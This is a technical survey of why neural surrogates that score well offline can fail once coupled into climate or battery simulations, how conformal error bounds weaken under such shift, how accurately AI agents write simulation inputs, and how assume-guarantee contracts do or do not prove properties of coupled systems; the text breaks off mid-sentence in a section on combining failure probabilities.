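A detailed cell model can take most of the computing time in a battery simulation, so an engineer may want to replace it with a surrogate, a fast model learned from data or simulations. Engineers usually run the slow model, record its inputs and outputs at every step, and train a neural network to reproduce the outputs. The training inputs all come from runs of the slow model, but once the surrogate runs inside the coupled simulation, its own outputs help determine its next inputs. If its heat output is slightly too high, the thermal unit returns a slightly higher temperature, and the surrogate may soon receive temperatures that never occurred in training.

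*ClimSim-Online* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes offline tests, which use a fixed set of recorded inputs, from online tests, in which the component runs inside the full simulation. Offline error is the error of a single step with correct inputs, while online error builds up over a coupled run. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes models that predict one step from models that remain reliable over many.

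### How a one-step error grows

Let $T_n$ be the correct temperature after $n$ steps, $e_n$ the error in the simulation with the surrogate, and $\delta(T)$ the new error that the surrogate makes in a step starting from temperature $T$. For small errors,

$$e_{n+1}\approx\lambda e_n+\delta(T_n+e_n).$$

The number $\lambda$ is the factor by which one step of the correct simulation multiplies a small temperature difference. Suppose the surrogate adds an error of 0.01 °C at every step. If cooling dominates and $\lambda=0.98$, the total error levels off at $0.01/(1-0.98)=0.5$ °C. If $\lambda=1$, it reaches 3 °C after 300 steps and keeps rising. If $\lambda=1.02$, as in a pack on its way to thermal runaway, the formula gives 190 °C after 300 steps. The formula doesn't apply to errors that large, but the simulation is clearly useless by then.

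The surrogate can also change the feedback. If its error grows by $d$ for each degree of warming, the factor in the recursion becomes $\lambda+d$. Suppose $d=0.03$ and the recorded temperatures stayed within 0.3 °C of their usual path. The faulty slope then adds at most 0.009 °C to the offline error, which is easy to overlook. In the coupled model, however, it raises a factor of 0.98 to 1.01, so errors grow instead of dying away. Two surrogates with the same offline score can therefore differ in whether errors shrink or grow once they are coupled.

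### Clouds in climate models

The best measurements of this problem come from climate models. Their grid cells are much larger than most clouds, so the models estimate the combined effect of clouds with components called parameterizations. Researchers have spent years trying to replace these with neural networks trained on simulations with finer grids.

Many early tests used an "aquaplanet", an imaginary Earth covered entirely by ocean, and even there the coupled runs often became unstable. *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (2024) reports that one earlier team kept a run stable for five months only by letting a conventional cloud simulation supply the cloud water. The paper's network also handled cloud water and wind, and ran stably with real continents on a coarse grid.

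Yu and colleagues made such tests easier to repeat. They recorded 5.7 billion pairs of inputs and outputs from a climate model that runs a small cloud simulation inside each column of air, and released software for putting trained networks back into the model.

In 2024, about 700 teams competed for a $50,000 prize to predict these outputs offline. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, then tested whether the winners' ideas worked online. They took five network designs from the winning teams and one from earlier work, trained each in five ways with three random starting points, and coupled all 90 networks to the climate model. Most runs were meant to last five simulated years, but memory problems led the researchers to judge the runs with extra inputs over four. Their descriptions imply the following failures:

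| Training method | Offline accuracy | Crashed or drifted badly, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | baseline | 3 |
| Network also predicts its own error | slightly better | 2 |
| Extra penalty for errors in vertical structure | slightly better | 1 |
| Each input supplied in three scalings | slightly better, much better for some high clouds | 10 |
| More input variables | better for every design | 5 |

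In total, 21 of the 90 runs failed. The extra inputs improved every design's offline scores, but the design with the best offline scores, the Squeezeformer, crashed within ten simulated days when it received them. ConvNeXt drifted badly with the standard inputs but had the lowest temperature errors of all with the extra ones. Networks that differed only in their random starting point had almost identical offline scores, yet in several cases one crashed and the others did not. The failure rates are rough because each combination had only three networks, but they show that an offline ranking is a poor guide to which network will fail.

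Most of the runs were stable, a large improvement on the early attempts. But every design made the tropical atmosphere too dry online, and the offline errors had similar patterns across designs, so a different network would probably not remove these errors.

Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, measured how far a cloud network could run as its training improved. They trained it on 12 days of a January simulation with a 5 km grid, then coupled it to the ICON climate model with an 80 km grid. The offline score is $R^2$, which would be 1 for perfect predictions:

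| Training samples | Offline $R^2$ | Length of stable run |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.67 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 0.69 | 4 months |
| 5 million | 0.72 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 0.73 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 0.74 | at least 10 years |

Sarauer and colleagues conclude that offline skill alone is not a good measure of online stability. Their results support this less clearly than those of Lin and colleagues, because in their tests better scores nearly always went with longer runs, although a smaller network that scored 0.71 lasted two years, longer than the one that scored 0.72. But the scores are so close that someone who saw only them could hardly have guessed that one network would last a few days and another a decade.

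A stable run can still be wrong. The learned scheme gave a global cloud cover of 68.5%, against 63.5% in observations and 64.4% with the conventional scheme. Its clouds reflected about 7 watts per square metre too much sunlight, an error larger than the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. When the researchers adjusted the rest of the model to match observations, the two schemes did equally well in January, but the learned one did much worse in July, a month missing from its training data. The learned scheme also made the whole simulation three times slower.

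Both studies fixed the sea surface temperature in advance. The same arrangement hid errors in heat flow from climate modellers before they coupled their atmosphere and ocean models. An "online" test therefore covers only the feedbacks included in the experiment. Running a cloud scheme for ten years over a fixed ocean does not test how it behaves when the ocean responds to it.

### Training inside the loop

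One remedy is to train the surrogate on inputs that it has helped to produce. Duncan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SamudrACE* with two neural networks that imitate the atmosphere and ocean of an existing climate model. They first trained each network separately, giving it correct data for the other component. When they joined the two, the error in average surface temperature was larger than for either network alone. They then trained the ocean network while it exchanged data with the atmosphere network, scoring it over 20 simulated days at a time. This cut the surface temperature error from 2.27 to 0.36 °C, with much of the improvement in the first pass through the data. After further training of both networks, the coupled model ran stably through 40 years held back for testing.

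In the same work, the two networks were trained on slightly different sea ice data because separate programs had prepared it, and early coupled versions had large temperature errors along icy coasts. Training both networks on the same ice data fixed this. Training the atmosphere network inside the loop also reduced the errors, because it adapted to the other network's ice. Loop training can therefore hide a faulty interface, just as calibration hides a faulty cooling figure, and the adapted network may do worse if someone later replaces its partner.

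The length of the training runs also limits which feedbacks are scored. Duncan and colleagues scored the atmosphere on only the first 12 hours of each run, before it could respond to an updated ocean. *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (2026) extends the scoring to at most about ten days, which includes the response to one or two ocean updates but not slower feedbacks. The 40 test years came from the same simulation as the training data, with constant greenhouse gases, so they don't show how the networks would behave in a warming climate.

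*FASST* (2026) instead uses an atmosphere network that computes the weather from recent sea surface temperature and sea ice, without using its own previous output. Errors therefore can't pass directly from one atmospheric step to the next, but they can still return through the ocean, which a conventional physics model simulates.

### Conservation laws, limits and fallbacks

Sarauer and colleagues found that the most important physical rule was that the amount of water can't be negative. Without it, their simulations crashed within days. The network's negative predictions were rare, and the researchers had already removed such cases from the training data, so they had to enforce the rule while the simulation ran. To run for ten years, the simulations also needed limits that kept the predicted rates of change within the range seen in training. These corrections typically affected fewer than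 one grid point in a thousand at each step.

When Sarauer and colleagues forced the network to conserve water in each grid cell, the model stayed stable but put clouds at the wrong heights. The constraint was physically wrong because falling rain moves water between cells. The conventional scheme conserves water over a whole column of air instead. They left the per-cell constraint out of the final version.

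A conservation law can be enforced only if the interface carries every quantity in the balance. Yu and colleagues say their dataset includes all the variables needed to enforce physical constraints, but Lin and colleagues report that it lacks the radiation entering and leaving at the top of the atmosphere, which a network needs to balance energy exactly.

Another safeguard is to return to the conventional scheme when the network is unreliable. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, moved a convection network trained on one climate model into another. The network predicts its own error as well as the effect of convection. When the predicted error is large, which happens mostly in moist, unstable air, the program mixes in the conventional scheme. Several of these mixtures gave better results than the conventional scheme alone, for example in rainfall statistics.

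The fallback improved accuracy, but stability came mainly from adding small random errors to the inputs during training. With this noise, the network ran for 20 years even without the conventional scheme. The recursion suggests that noise may help because it trains the network on inputs slightly off the correct path, where a faulty slope produces visible errors. The fallback relies on the network's estimate of its own error, which was learned from the same data as everything else. In conditions unlike any in training, the network may be wrong and still estimate a small error. Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs might be more reliable there.

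Moving the network also created a risk of counting heating by radiation twice. The network's training targets combined this heating with convection, but the new climate model already calculated it elsewhere. Heuer and colleagues therefore had to estimate the heating and subtract it from the targets before training. They note that some rainfall may still be counted twice.

### Networks trained apart and joined later

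To train a network on coupled simulations, someone must first build and run them. *GenCP* (2026) estimates that producing this data takes at least five times the resources needed to produce data from separate simulations. Several groups have therefore tried training a separate network for each physical process and combining the networks only at prediction time.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *M2PDE*, use diffusion models, which produce a solution by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Each model learns one field, such as temperature, for given values of the others. Their method relies on a rule of probability. If $z_i$ is one field and $z_{\neq i}$ stands for all the others, then

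$$\log p(z_1,\dots,z_N)=\log p(z_i\mid z_{\neq i})+\log p(z_{\neq i}).$$

The last term does not contain $z_i$, so changing $z_i$ affects the probability of the joint solution exactly as it affects the probability of $z_i$ given the other fields. The separately trained models therefore provide all the slopes needed to find a joint solution. In practice, the program must use estimates of the other fields while it removes the noise, and each network has learned the right slopes only for fields like those in its training data.

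Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simplified nuclear fuel plate, in which neutrons heat the solid, coolant carries the heat away, and the temperatures affect the neutrons. For comparison they trained ordinary surrogates on the same separate data and repeated the exchange between them until the values settled. These are the average errors with one of the two network types they tried:

| Field | Ordinary, other fields given | Ordinary, coupled | M2PDE, other fields given | M2PDE, coupled |
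|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons | 0.18% | 4.5% | 0.74% | 1.4% |
| Solid temperature | 0.08% | 18.2% | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| Coolant | 0.09% | 8.0% | 0.23% | 3.9% |

The ordinary surrogates were more accurate than M2PDE on every field when they received correct inputs, but less accurate on every field when coupled. With the other network type, their error in the solid temperature rose from 0.04% with correct inputs to 32% when coupled. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the repeated exchange of intermediate guesses that the training data did not include. On an easier problem, with two reacting and diffusing chemicals, the ordinary surrogates did almost as well as M2PDE.

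Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to a block of 64 fuel elements after training it on elements from a block of 16, and its temperature error was below 1%. One of the ordinary surrogates diverged on the larger block even after they adjusted the relaxation.

In the table, M2PDE's coupled errors are still up to 20 times its errors with given inputs, and up to about 56 times with the other network type. Zhang and colleagues found M2PDE less accurate than networks trained directly on coupled data. The reference solution for the fuel plate came from operator splitting with an exchange at each time step, so the percentages measure distance from another approximation, not from a monolithic solution.

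*GenCP* also trains on separate processes, and derives an error guarantee from operator-splitting theory. In *CoupledFlow*, Tran and Bui (2026) instead train each process on the full coupled state. They prove an upper bound on the distance between the distributions of predicted and correct solutions. The bound depends on the training error and on how smooth the learned function is. It applies to the predictions as a group and does not limit the error in the temperature of any one cell.

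### Statistical error bounds

Conformal prediction is a popular way to put an error bound on a network without examining its internals. Suppose an engineer tests a surrogate on 99 recorded cases and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If a new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so there is at least a 95% chance that it will be no larger than the 95th error on the list. The method assumes nothing about the network or the distribution of its errors, but it requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability.

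Coupling breaks this condition if the 99 cases came from the slow model, because the surrogate influences the simulation that produces the new inputs. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes the same problem in control, where the controller in use leads the system into different states from those reached by the controller that collected the data.

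A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) shows how much of the guarantee survives. If the intended failure rate is $\alpha$ and the new cases follow a different distribution, the error stays within the bound with probability at least

$$1-\alpha-\rho.$$

Here $\rho$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\rho=0.2$, a 95% guarantee becomes a 75% one. If the coupled simulation moves entirely outside the recorded conditions, $\rho$ is 1 and there is no guarantee. An engineer can't calculate $\rho$ from the offline data alone, because it depends on which conditions the simulation reaches when it runs with the surrogate.

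Each way of repairing the guarantee requires an additional assumption or more information. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC* divides the inputs into small regions and assumes that the errors change little within each one. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) lists methods that give more weight to recorded cases resembling the new ones, or that adjust the bound during the run. Weighting requires knowing how the inputs have shifted, and adjusting the bound requires correct answers during the run, from a sensor or a slower solver.

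The engineer could also test the finished coupled simulation 99 times against one that uses the slow model and record the largest error in each run. The bound would then cover whole runs, provided new runs start from conditions drawn the same way. This test would require a working coupled version of the slow model, which the surrogate may have been meant to avoid.

Even this bound may fail once someone acts on it. If the engineer uses it to set a wider safety margin for the charging controller, the controller will charge the pack differently, and the surrogate's errors will change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies this problem and proposes allowing for the shift in errors each time the margins change.

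### Couplings written by AI agents

AI agents now write simulations as well as serving as parts of them. No published study seems to measure how often they get interfaces wrong, but some measure closely related errors. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to set up simulations of carbon dioxide stored underground. Without help, it produced files in a valid format in 5 of 20 attempts. With documentation and examples, all 20 were valid, but none passed the checks on physics and on agreement with the request. All 20 passed only when conventional code, rather than the model, calculated the initial pressures and well settings.

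These two test problems involved only fluid flow, and the researchers had used them while developing the code, so the result of 20 out of 20 is probably optimistic. They also tried a case with five regions exchanging heat, which needs 56 mutually consistent files. Even with a complete working example for the same layout, the model produced about 43 files and no runnable simulation in five attempts. When conventional code supplied the missing files, all five attempts worked. Stronger models may well do better without this help.

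Errors that did not stop the simulation from running are more worrying. In one problem, the model was asked for an injection of 2 kilograms per second that stopped after four years, but it wrote files that injected 5 or 10 kilograms per second and never stopped. The simulations passed the conservation check because the stored gas matched the gas injected. In another test, Taverniers and colleagues deliberately gave the sealing rock the permeability of the storage rock below it. The value had the right units and was within a plausible range, and the simulation again passed every physics check.

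*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) measures how common such errors are in models of mechanical systems. On average, the eight best open-weight language models failed to produce a simulation that the solver could complete in 9.9% of tasks. In another 17.1%, the simulation ran but contained physical or geometric errors that were hard to detect. People make these mistakes too, and on the easier tasks the best proprietary model made about as many errors as it found in the human-written task descriptions and reference solutions.

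There is less evidence for strongly coupled problems. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers with varying experience used AI agents to build a model of a device that converts carbon dioxide, without writing code themselves. The agents followed a detailed guide, so an expert had already worked out how the parts should connect.

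## Proving the whole from guarantees about the parts

Engineers would like to build formal proofs the way they build models, one part at a time. Each supplier would prove a guarantee about its own unit, and whoever joined the units would only have to check that the guarantees are compatible. This works well when influence runs in one direction. When two parts depend on each other, as a battery pack and its cooler do, the argument can fail even if every supplier's proof is correct.

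### Contracts as sets of behaviours

Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, write the two halves of a contract, its assumption and its guarantee, as sets. Let $M$ be the set of all possible behaviours, where one behaviour is a complete record of the system's variables over time. The assumption $A$ and the guarantee $G$ are subsets of $M$, and a part meets the contract if each of its behaviours in $A$ is also in $G$. Outside $A$ the part may do anything, so the full promise is

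$$\hat G = G\cup(M\setminus A).$$

Contract 2 refines contract 1 if it assumes no more and promises no less:

$$A_2\supseteq A_1,\qquad \hat G_2\subseteq\hat G_1.$$

A cooler that holds 27 °C for any heat below 3 kW, for example, can replace one that holds 28 °C for any heat below 2.5 kW. Composing two contracts gives

$$\hat G=\hat G_1\cap\hat G_2,\qquad A=(A_1\cap A_2)\cup(M\setminus\hat G).$$

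The last term is included because behaviours outside $\hat G$ cannot occur if both parts satisfy their guarantees, so the composed contract need not exclude them.

Users of the joined system need a contract that covers only its outer connections. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) introduced a program that computes such contracts. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) gives a small example. The first part accepts an input $i$ between 0 and 2 and guarantees an output $o\le 3-i$. The second part accepts any $o\le5$ and guarantees an output $o'$ with $o+2o'\ge6$. Since $o$ is never more than 3, the second part's assumption always holds, and Pacti eliminates $o$ to get $2o'\ge i+3$.

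Eliminating variables usually loosens the contract, and the result depends on the order in which the engineer joins the parts. Graebener and colleagues point out that a contract permitting every behaviour would be correct but useless.

### A circular argument about a battery

Suppose a pack's supplier guarantees that it produces at most 2 kW of heat as long as the coolant stays below 30 °C. The cooler's supplier guarantees coolant at no more than 28 °C as long as the heat stays below 2.5 kW. These guarantees alone don't prove that the joined system stays within 2 kW and 28 °C, even though each guaranteed limit satisfies the other part's assumption. The pack's guarantee applies only if the coolant is cool enough, which depends on the cooler's guarantee, which applies only if the pack's heat is low enough.

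The set formulas show the gap. With $q$ for the heat in kilowatts and $T$ for the coolant temperature, the two promises are

$$\hat G_1:\ q\le2\ \text{or}\ T\ge30,\qquad \hat G_2:\ T\le28\ \text{or}\ q\ge2.5.$$

Both are true in the intended region, where $q\le2$ and $T\le28$, and also whenever $q\ge2.5$ and $T\ge30$. A pack that puts 3 kW into coolant at 35 °C therefore breaks neither contract. The composed assumption $A$ excludes exactly this second region, but nobody outside the system can enforce it, because heat and coolant temperature are both internal. Graebener and colleagues call a contract idle when its assumptions do not hold. Both contracts are idle at 3 kW and 35 °C, so neither supplier has broken a promise.

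In an even simpler example without physics, one part sets $x$ equal to $y$, and the other sets $y$ equal to $x$. These equations form an algebraic loop in which every pair of equal values is a solution. Each part satisfies a contract that it outputs zero if it receives zero. But $x=y=1$ satisfies both equations and both contracts, so the contracts together don't guarantee that the values are zero.

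In a diagram of the system, an arrow runs from one part to another if the first is capable of violating the second's assumption. Kanno and colleagues prove that the specification for the whole follows from the contracts alone if and only if every guarantee fits its neighbours' assumptions and the arrows form no cycle. An engineer could remove an arrow by showing that the pack cannot produce 2.5 kW at any coolant temperature, or could treat the pack and cooler as one part and prove their joint behaviour directly, which takes a larger calculation. Otherwise, the proof needs some fact about how the parts respond over time.

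### Delays, margins and a safe start

A delay and a zero start repair the simple example:

$$x_{n+1}=y_n,\qquad y_{n+1}=x_n,\qquad x_0=y_0=0.$$

Both values start at zero, and if both are zero at step $n$, both are zero at step $n+1$, so by induction they are always zero. Both repairs, the delay and the zero start, are necessary. If the values start at 1, they stay at 1 even with the delay. Without the delay, the initial zeros do not determine the next values.

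The battery needs the same kind of guarantee. If the coolant has stayed below 30 °C up to step $n$, the battery must keep its heat output within 2 kW up to step $n+1$, and the cooler must meet the corresponding guarantee. Kanno and colleagues note that known methods for building controllers with this stronger property cover only restricted classes of specifications.

Continuous time has no next step. In *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024) work out the conditions for hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden jumps. A part satisfies its contract weakly if its guarantee holds for as long as its assumption has held. It satisfies the contract strongly if the guarantee also holds at the start and always outlasts the assumption, either for some further time or through the next jump. Weak satisfaction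 is enough for a chain of parts. For a loop, Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud require strong satisfaction, a guarantee that fits inside the assumption, and a guarantee set that includes its boundary ("at most 28 °C" instead of "below 28 °C"). The proof relies on the last moment at which the guarantee holds, which might not exist without the boundary.

An ordinary differential equation can lack the necessary delay. Their counterexample includes a part that obeys $\dot x=\sqrt[3]{w}$ and starts at zero. If its input $w$ stays at zero, so does $x$. Feeding the output back gives $\dot x=\sqrt[3]{x}$, which has the solution $x=0$ but also

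$$x(t)=\left(\tfrac23t\right)^{3/2}.$$

The system can leave zero without any push, although the part satisfies its contract weakly and starts in the right place.

A margin often solves the problem. Suppose the coolant starts at no more than 28 °C and its temperature never jumps. It then needs some time to climb from 28 °C to 29 °C, so a cooler that weakly satisfies a limit of 28 °C strongly satisfies a limit of 29 °C. Since 29 °C is still below the 30 °C that the pack assumes, the gap between 28 °C and 30 °C makes the circular argument valid. The pack doesn't need a delay of its own, because only one of the two contracts in the loop has to be strongly satisfied.

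Sudden jumps in the coolant temperature reduce the margin. If switching a valve can change the temperature at the pack by up to $\beta$ degrees, Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud loosen the guarantee by slightly more than $\beta$. A jump of 3 degrees would put the loosened limit above 31 °C, and their result would no longer apply.

Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud's conclusion also holds only for the duration of the modelled run, so it would not extend past the infinite rattling of the loose cell described earlier. They leave to later research the tools for checking whether a system satisfies a contract.

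### The small-gain theorem

The limits of 2 kW and 28 °C have to come from somewhere. The small-gain theorem, which control theorists developed in the 1960s, derives such limits from how strongly each part responds to the other. Let $\|y\|$ be the largest size that a signal $y$ reaches between the start and some chosen time, and suppose the two parts' outputs satisfy

$$\|y_1\|\le g_1\|y_2\|+b_1,\qquad \|y_2\|\le g_2\|y_1\|+b_2.$$

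The gains $g_1$ and $g_2$ limit how much each part amplifies its input, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ cover outside disturbances. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

$$\|y_1\|\le\frac{b_1+g_1b_2}{1-g_1g_2}\qquad\text{if } g_1g_2<1.$$

The bound is the same for every chosen time, so it holds for the whole run, provided the coupled equations have a solution throughout. In the loop where $x$ copies $y$ and $y$ copies $x$, both gains are 1, so their product is 1 and the theorem gives no bound.

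Suppose the battery normally produces 1.5 kW of heat with coolant at 26 °C. Each extra degree of coolant temperature adds at most 0.1 kW of heat, each extra kilowatt warms the coolant by at most 4 degrees, and hard driving adds up to 0.3 kW. The product of the two gains is 0.4, so the heat rises by at most $0.3/(1-0.4)=0.5$ kW and the coolant by at most 2 degrees. This proves that the heat stays within 2 kW and the coolant within 28 °C, without assuming either limit in advance.

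The denominator is the same as in the earlier loop-gain arithmetic, but here it bounds the response to any disturbance, not just a steady one. However, the bound can be loose because the theorem uses only the sizes of the responses, not their direction. A steady loop gain of −0.9 cuts a constant disturbance roughly in half, while the theorem's bound allows a tenfold increase. Passivity complements the theorem because it constrains the direction of energy flow but allows any gain.

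For nonlinear parts, functions replace the constant gains. The condition is then roughly that a signal of any size shrinks after going once around the loop.

### Certified parts and certified wiring

A real pack has many loops, and an engineer would like one rule that covers any wiring diagram. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, proposed such a rule in April. They describe each part as a Moore machine. It has a state $s$, an output $v(s)$ that depends only on the state, and an update $u(s,i)$ that gives the next state when the input is $i$. A certificate consists of three conditions: $\varphi$ picks out the safe states, $\alpha$ the acceptable inputs and $\gamma$ the promised outputs. It is valid if

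$$\varphi(s)\wedge\alpha(i)\Rightarrow\varphi(u(s,i)),\qquad \varphi(s)\Rightarrow\gamma(v(s)).$$

In words, an acceptable input takes a safe state to another safe state, and every safe state produces a promised output. For the cooler, a safe state could be one where the coolant is at no more than 28 °C, and an acceptable input could be heat below 2.5 kW. Each part's output depends on its state and not directly on its current input, which provides the delay that the circular argument requires. The argument also requires each part to start in a safe state.

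Capucci and Myers give the wiring a certificate of its own. Suppose $o$ collects the outputs of all the parts and $a$ is the input from outside. The wiring sends inputs $w^\sharp(o,a)$ to the parts and passes $w(o)$ to the outside. It is certified if

$$\gamma_{\text{parts}}(o)\wedge\alpha_{\text{whole}}(a)\Rightarrow\alpha_{\text{parts}}(w^\sharp(o,a)),\qquad \gamma_{\text{parts}}(o)\Rightarrow\gamma_{\text{whole}}(w(o)).$$

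The parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside, must imply every part's assumption. The parts' guarantees must also imply the guarantee for the whole. In the general version, acceptable inputs can depend on the current output. Capucci and Myers prove that certified parts joined by certified wiring form a certified whole, which can serve as a part of something larger.

For the battery, the wiring check only has to confirm that 2 is less than 2.5 and 28 is less than 30. It uses only interface variables, so suppliers could keep their equations secret. It covers only the wires in the diagram, so it cannot reveal a missing connection.

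A second rule transfers a certificate from a simple model to a detailed one if some map from detailed states to simple states agrees exactly with how both models evolve. Most simplified engineering models only approximate the detailed ones, so the rule would not apply to them without some allowance for error.

For differential equations, Capucci and Myers extend the approach to Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function $\varphi$ is an energy-like quantity that is zero at a steady state and positive everywhere else. If it keeps falling, the system returns to the steady state. For a part with an input $a$, measured as a deviation from its normal value, the condition is

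$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt}\le\alpha(a)-\kappa(\varphi),$$

where $\alpha(a)$ measures the disturbance and $\kappa$ is zero at zero and increases from there. The energy then falls whenever it is large compared with the disturbance.

Capucci and Myers certify a joined system by adding the parts' functions. The parts disturb each other, which reduces the decay. They call this reduction the slack. Slack accumulates with more wiring, and the whole is certified stable only if some decay remains.

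A simplified battery shows what can go wrong. Let $\varphi_1$ be the excess heat in kilowatts and $\varphi_2$ the excess coolant temperature in degrees, with the same gains as before:

$$\dot\varphi_1\le-\varphi_1+0.1\,\varphi_2,\qquad \dot\varphi_2\le-\varphi_2+4\,\varphi_1.$$

Adding them gives $3\varphi_1-0.9\varphi_2$ as the limit on the rate of change. This can be positive, so the check fails, even though the small-gain theorem shows that the loop is stable. Giving the heat a weight of 6 changes the limit to

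$$\frac{d}{dt}(6\varphi_1+\varphi_2)\le-2\varphi_1-0.4\,\varphi_2,$$

which is negative whenever there is any excess, and the proof succeeds. Any weight between 4 and 10 would do. With two parts such a weight is easy to find, but with hundreds it becomes a search problem of its own.

Capucci and Myers focus on the abstract algebra and leave practical implementation to future work. Their rule shows what an engineer would have to check, but not how hard it would be to find certificates for a real battery or power grid.

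### What modular proofs cost

A proof about one part has to cover everything its neighbour's contract permits, including behaviour that never occurs. If a cell's contract separately lists a range of 3.2 to 4.0 volts and a current of up to 100 amperes, it permits 400 watts. But if the voltage always falls to 3.2 at full current, the cell delivers only 320 watts at that current. A contract can exclude some of the behaviour that never occurs by stating how the variables are related, but then the supplier has to reveal more.

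Measurement errors widen the limits further. Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2018), in *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification*, consider a robot that tracks an obstacle with a top speed of $S$. Between two exact readings a time $\Delta t$ apart, the obstacle moves by at most $S\,\Delta t$. If each reading can be wrong by $\Lambda$, it may appear to move by

$$S\,\Delta t+2\Lambda,$$

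because the first reading can be too low and the second too high. The robot's contract has to allow for the larger movement, and its makers have to prove the controller safe again. Kanno and colleagues describe the general trade-off: dividing a system into smaller parts makes each calculation cheaper but leaves more of the neighbours' behaviour uncertain.

Someone also has to find assumptions that all the parts can satisfy at once. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) automates the search. The method computes the largest disturbance that one part can tolerate, turns it into a limit on its neighbour's behaviour, and then computes what the neighbour can tolerate under that limit. It repeats these steps until the limits stop changing. If the procedure stops, the contracts are correct. For two parts, the assumptions are also the widest possible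 among those that set one limit on the disturbance's size. With three or more, the user has to divide each part's tolerance among its neighbours, and a poor division can make the contracts stricter than necessary.

Monir and colleagues tried the method on a model of a five-unit power network that had to be within 45 volts of its nominal 450 volts at step 15. The tolerable disturbances ranged from about 25 volts for one unit to 76 for another. In a smaller example, they had no exact calculation available, so they estimated the tolerance from 13 samples with 95% confidence. The contracts in that example therefore rest partly on a statistical estimate rather than a proof.

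The clearest measurements of what modular proof saves come from Müller and colleagues. They use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that mix computer decisions with continuous motion, and a theorem prover called KeYmaera X. Their software builds the proof for the whole from the proofs for the parts, and the prover's small core checks every step. An error in the building software therefore cannot produce a false theorem. They compared this with proving each system in one piece, on a laptop:

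| System | Parts proved separately (s) | One piece (s) | Manual steps, separate | Manual steps, one piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robot | 189 | 1,934 | 0 | 0 |
| European train control | 914 | 15,306 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 718 | 902 | 31 | 96 |
| Car following another car | 753 | 568 | 50 | 131 |

The published total for the train is 873 seconds, but its three components add up to 914. Where the prover needed no human help, separate proofs were 10 to 17 times faster. For the two cars, separate proofs were slower, partly because the interface added variables to a small model. Separate proofs more than halved the manual work in both cases that needed any.

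All four systems have only two parts, which exchange readings or commands at separate moments. A cell and its coolant exchange heat continuously, so applying the method to them would require a contract that bounds what happens between exchanges.

Pacti is much faster on the problems it can express. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) describes a version limited to linear inequalities. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, add requirements about time, such as "always" and "again and again". They tested the extension on a simplified emergency-braking system with a supervisor that chooses the speed, a vehicle that follows the command, and a component that predicts the remaining distance to an obstacle. Pacti took a median of 0.93 seconds to compute a contract for the three together and the requirements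 a replacement supervisor would have to meet.

The composed contract contained a requirement that was not in any of the three parts' contracts: unless a warning is active, the obstacle must be at least 20 metres away. Warnings begin only at 15 metres. Between 15 and 20 metres, the supervisor can command a speed below 2 metres per second in its moving mode, which the vehicle's contract doesn't allow. Narter and colleagues rightly present this as a success for the method, but the requirement is hard to satisfy. The contract predicts that a car 20 metres from a stationary obstacle will be at least 15.5 metres away one second later. A car that keeps approaching therefore has to enter the range between 15 and 20 metres, where the composed guarantee no longer applies.

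The computing time depends heavily on how many internal variables have to be eliminated. In one family of yes-or-no problems, eliminating two variables took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds, and eight took more than 600 seconds. With ordinary numbers and linear inequalities, eliminating up to eight took less than 0.8 seconds. A battery model with thousands of internal connections is far outside either range, unless engineers can divide it into groups with few connections between them.

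To stay fast, Pacti sometimes returns a stricter assumption or a weaker guarantee than necessary. Narter and colleagues checked it on 16,000 small random problems and found no incorrect results. In the nontrivial cases, it found the exact answer 35.3% of the time when it had to strengthen a condition and 78.6% of the time when it had to weaken one. If Pacti fails to show that one contract refines another, the refinement may still be true. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence of danger, and an engineer who gets one has to decide whether to look for a better proof or redesign a system that may already be safe.

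### Combining probabilities

The contracts above allow no exceptions, but suppliers can rarely promise that much. Suppose the pack breaks its contract with probability $p_1$ over a year, meaning that its assumption holds and its guarantee fails, and the cooler does so with probability $p_2$. If the circular argument is otherwise sound, the whole can fail only when at least one part breaks its contract, so

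$$P(\text{whole fails})\le p_1+p_2.$$

This bound holds however the failures are related. If they are independent, the engineer can multiply the two probabilities of success, and the chance of at least one failure becomes

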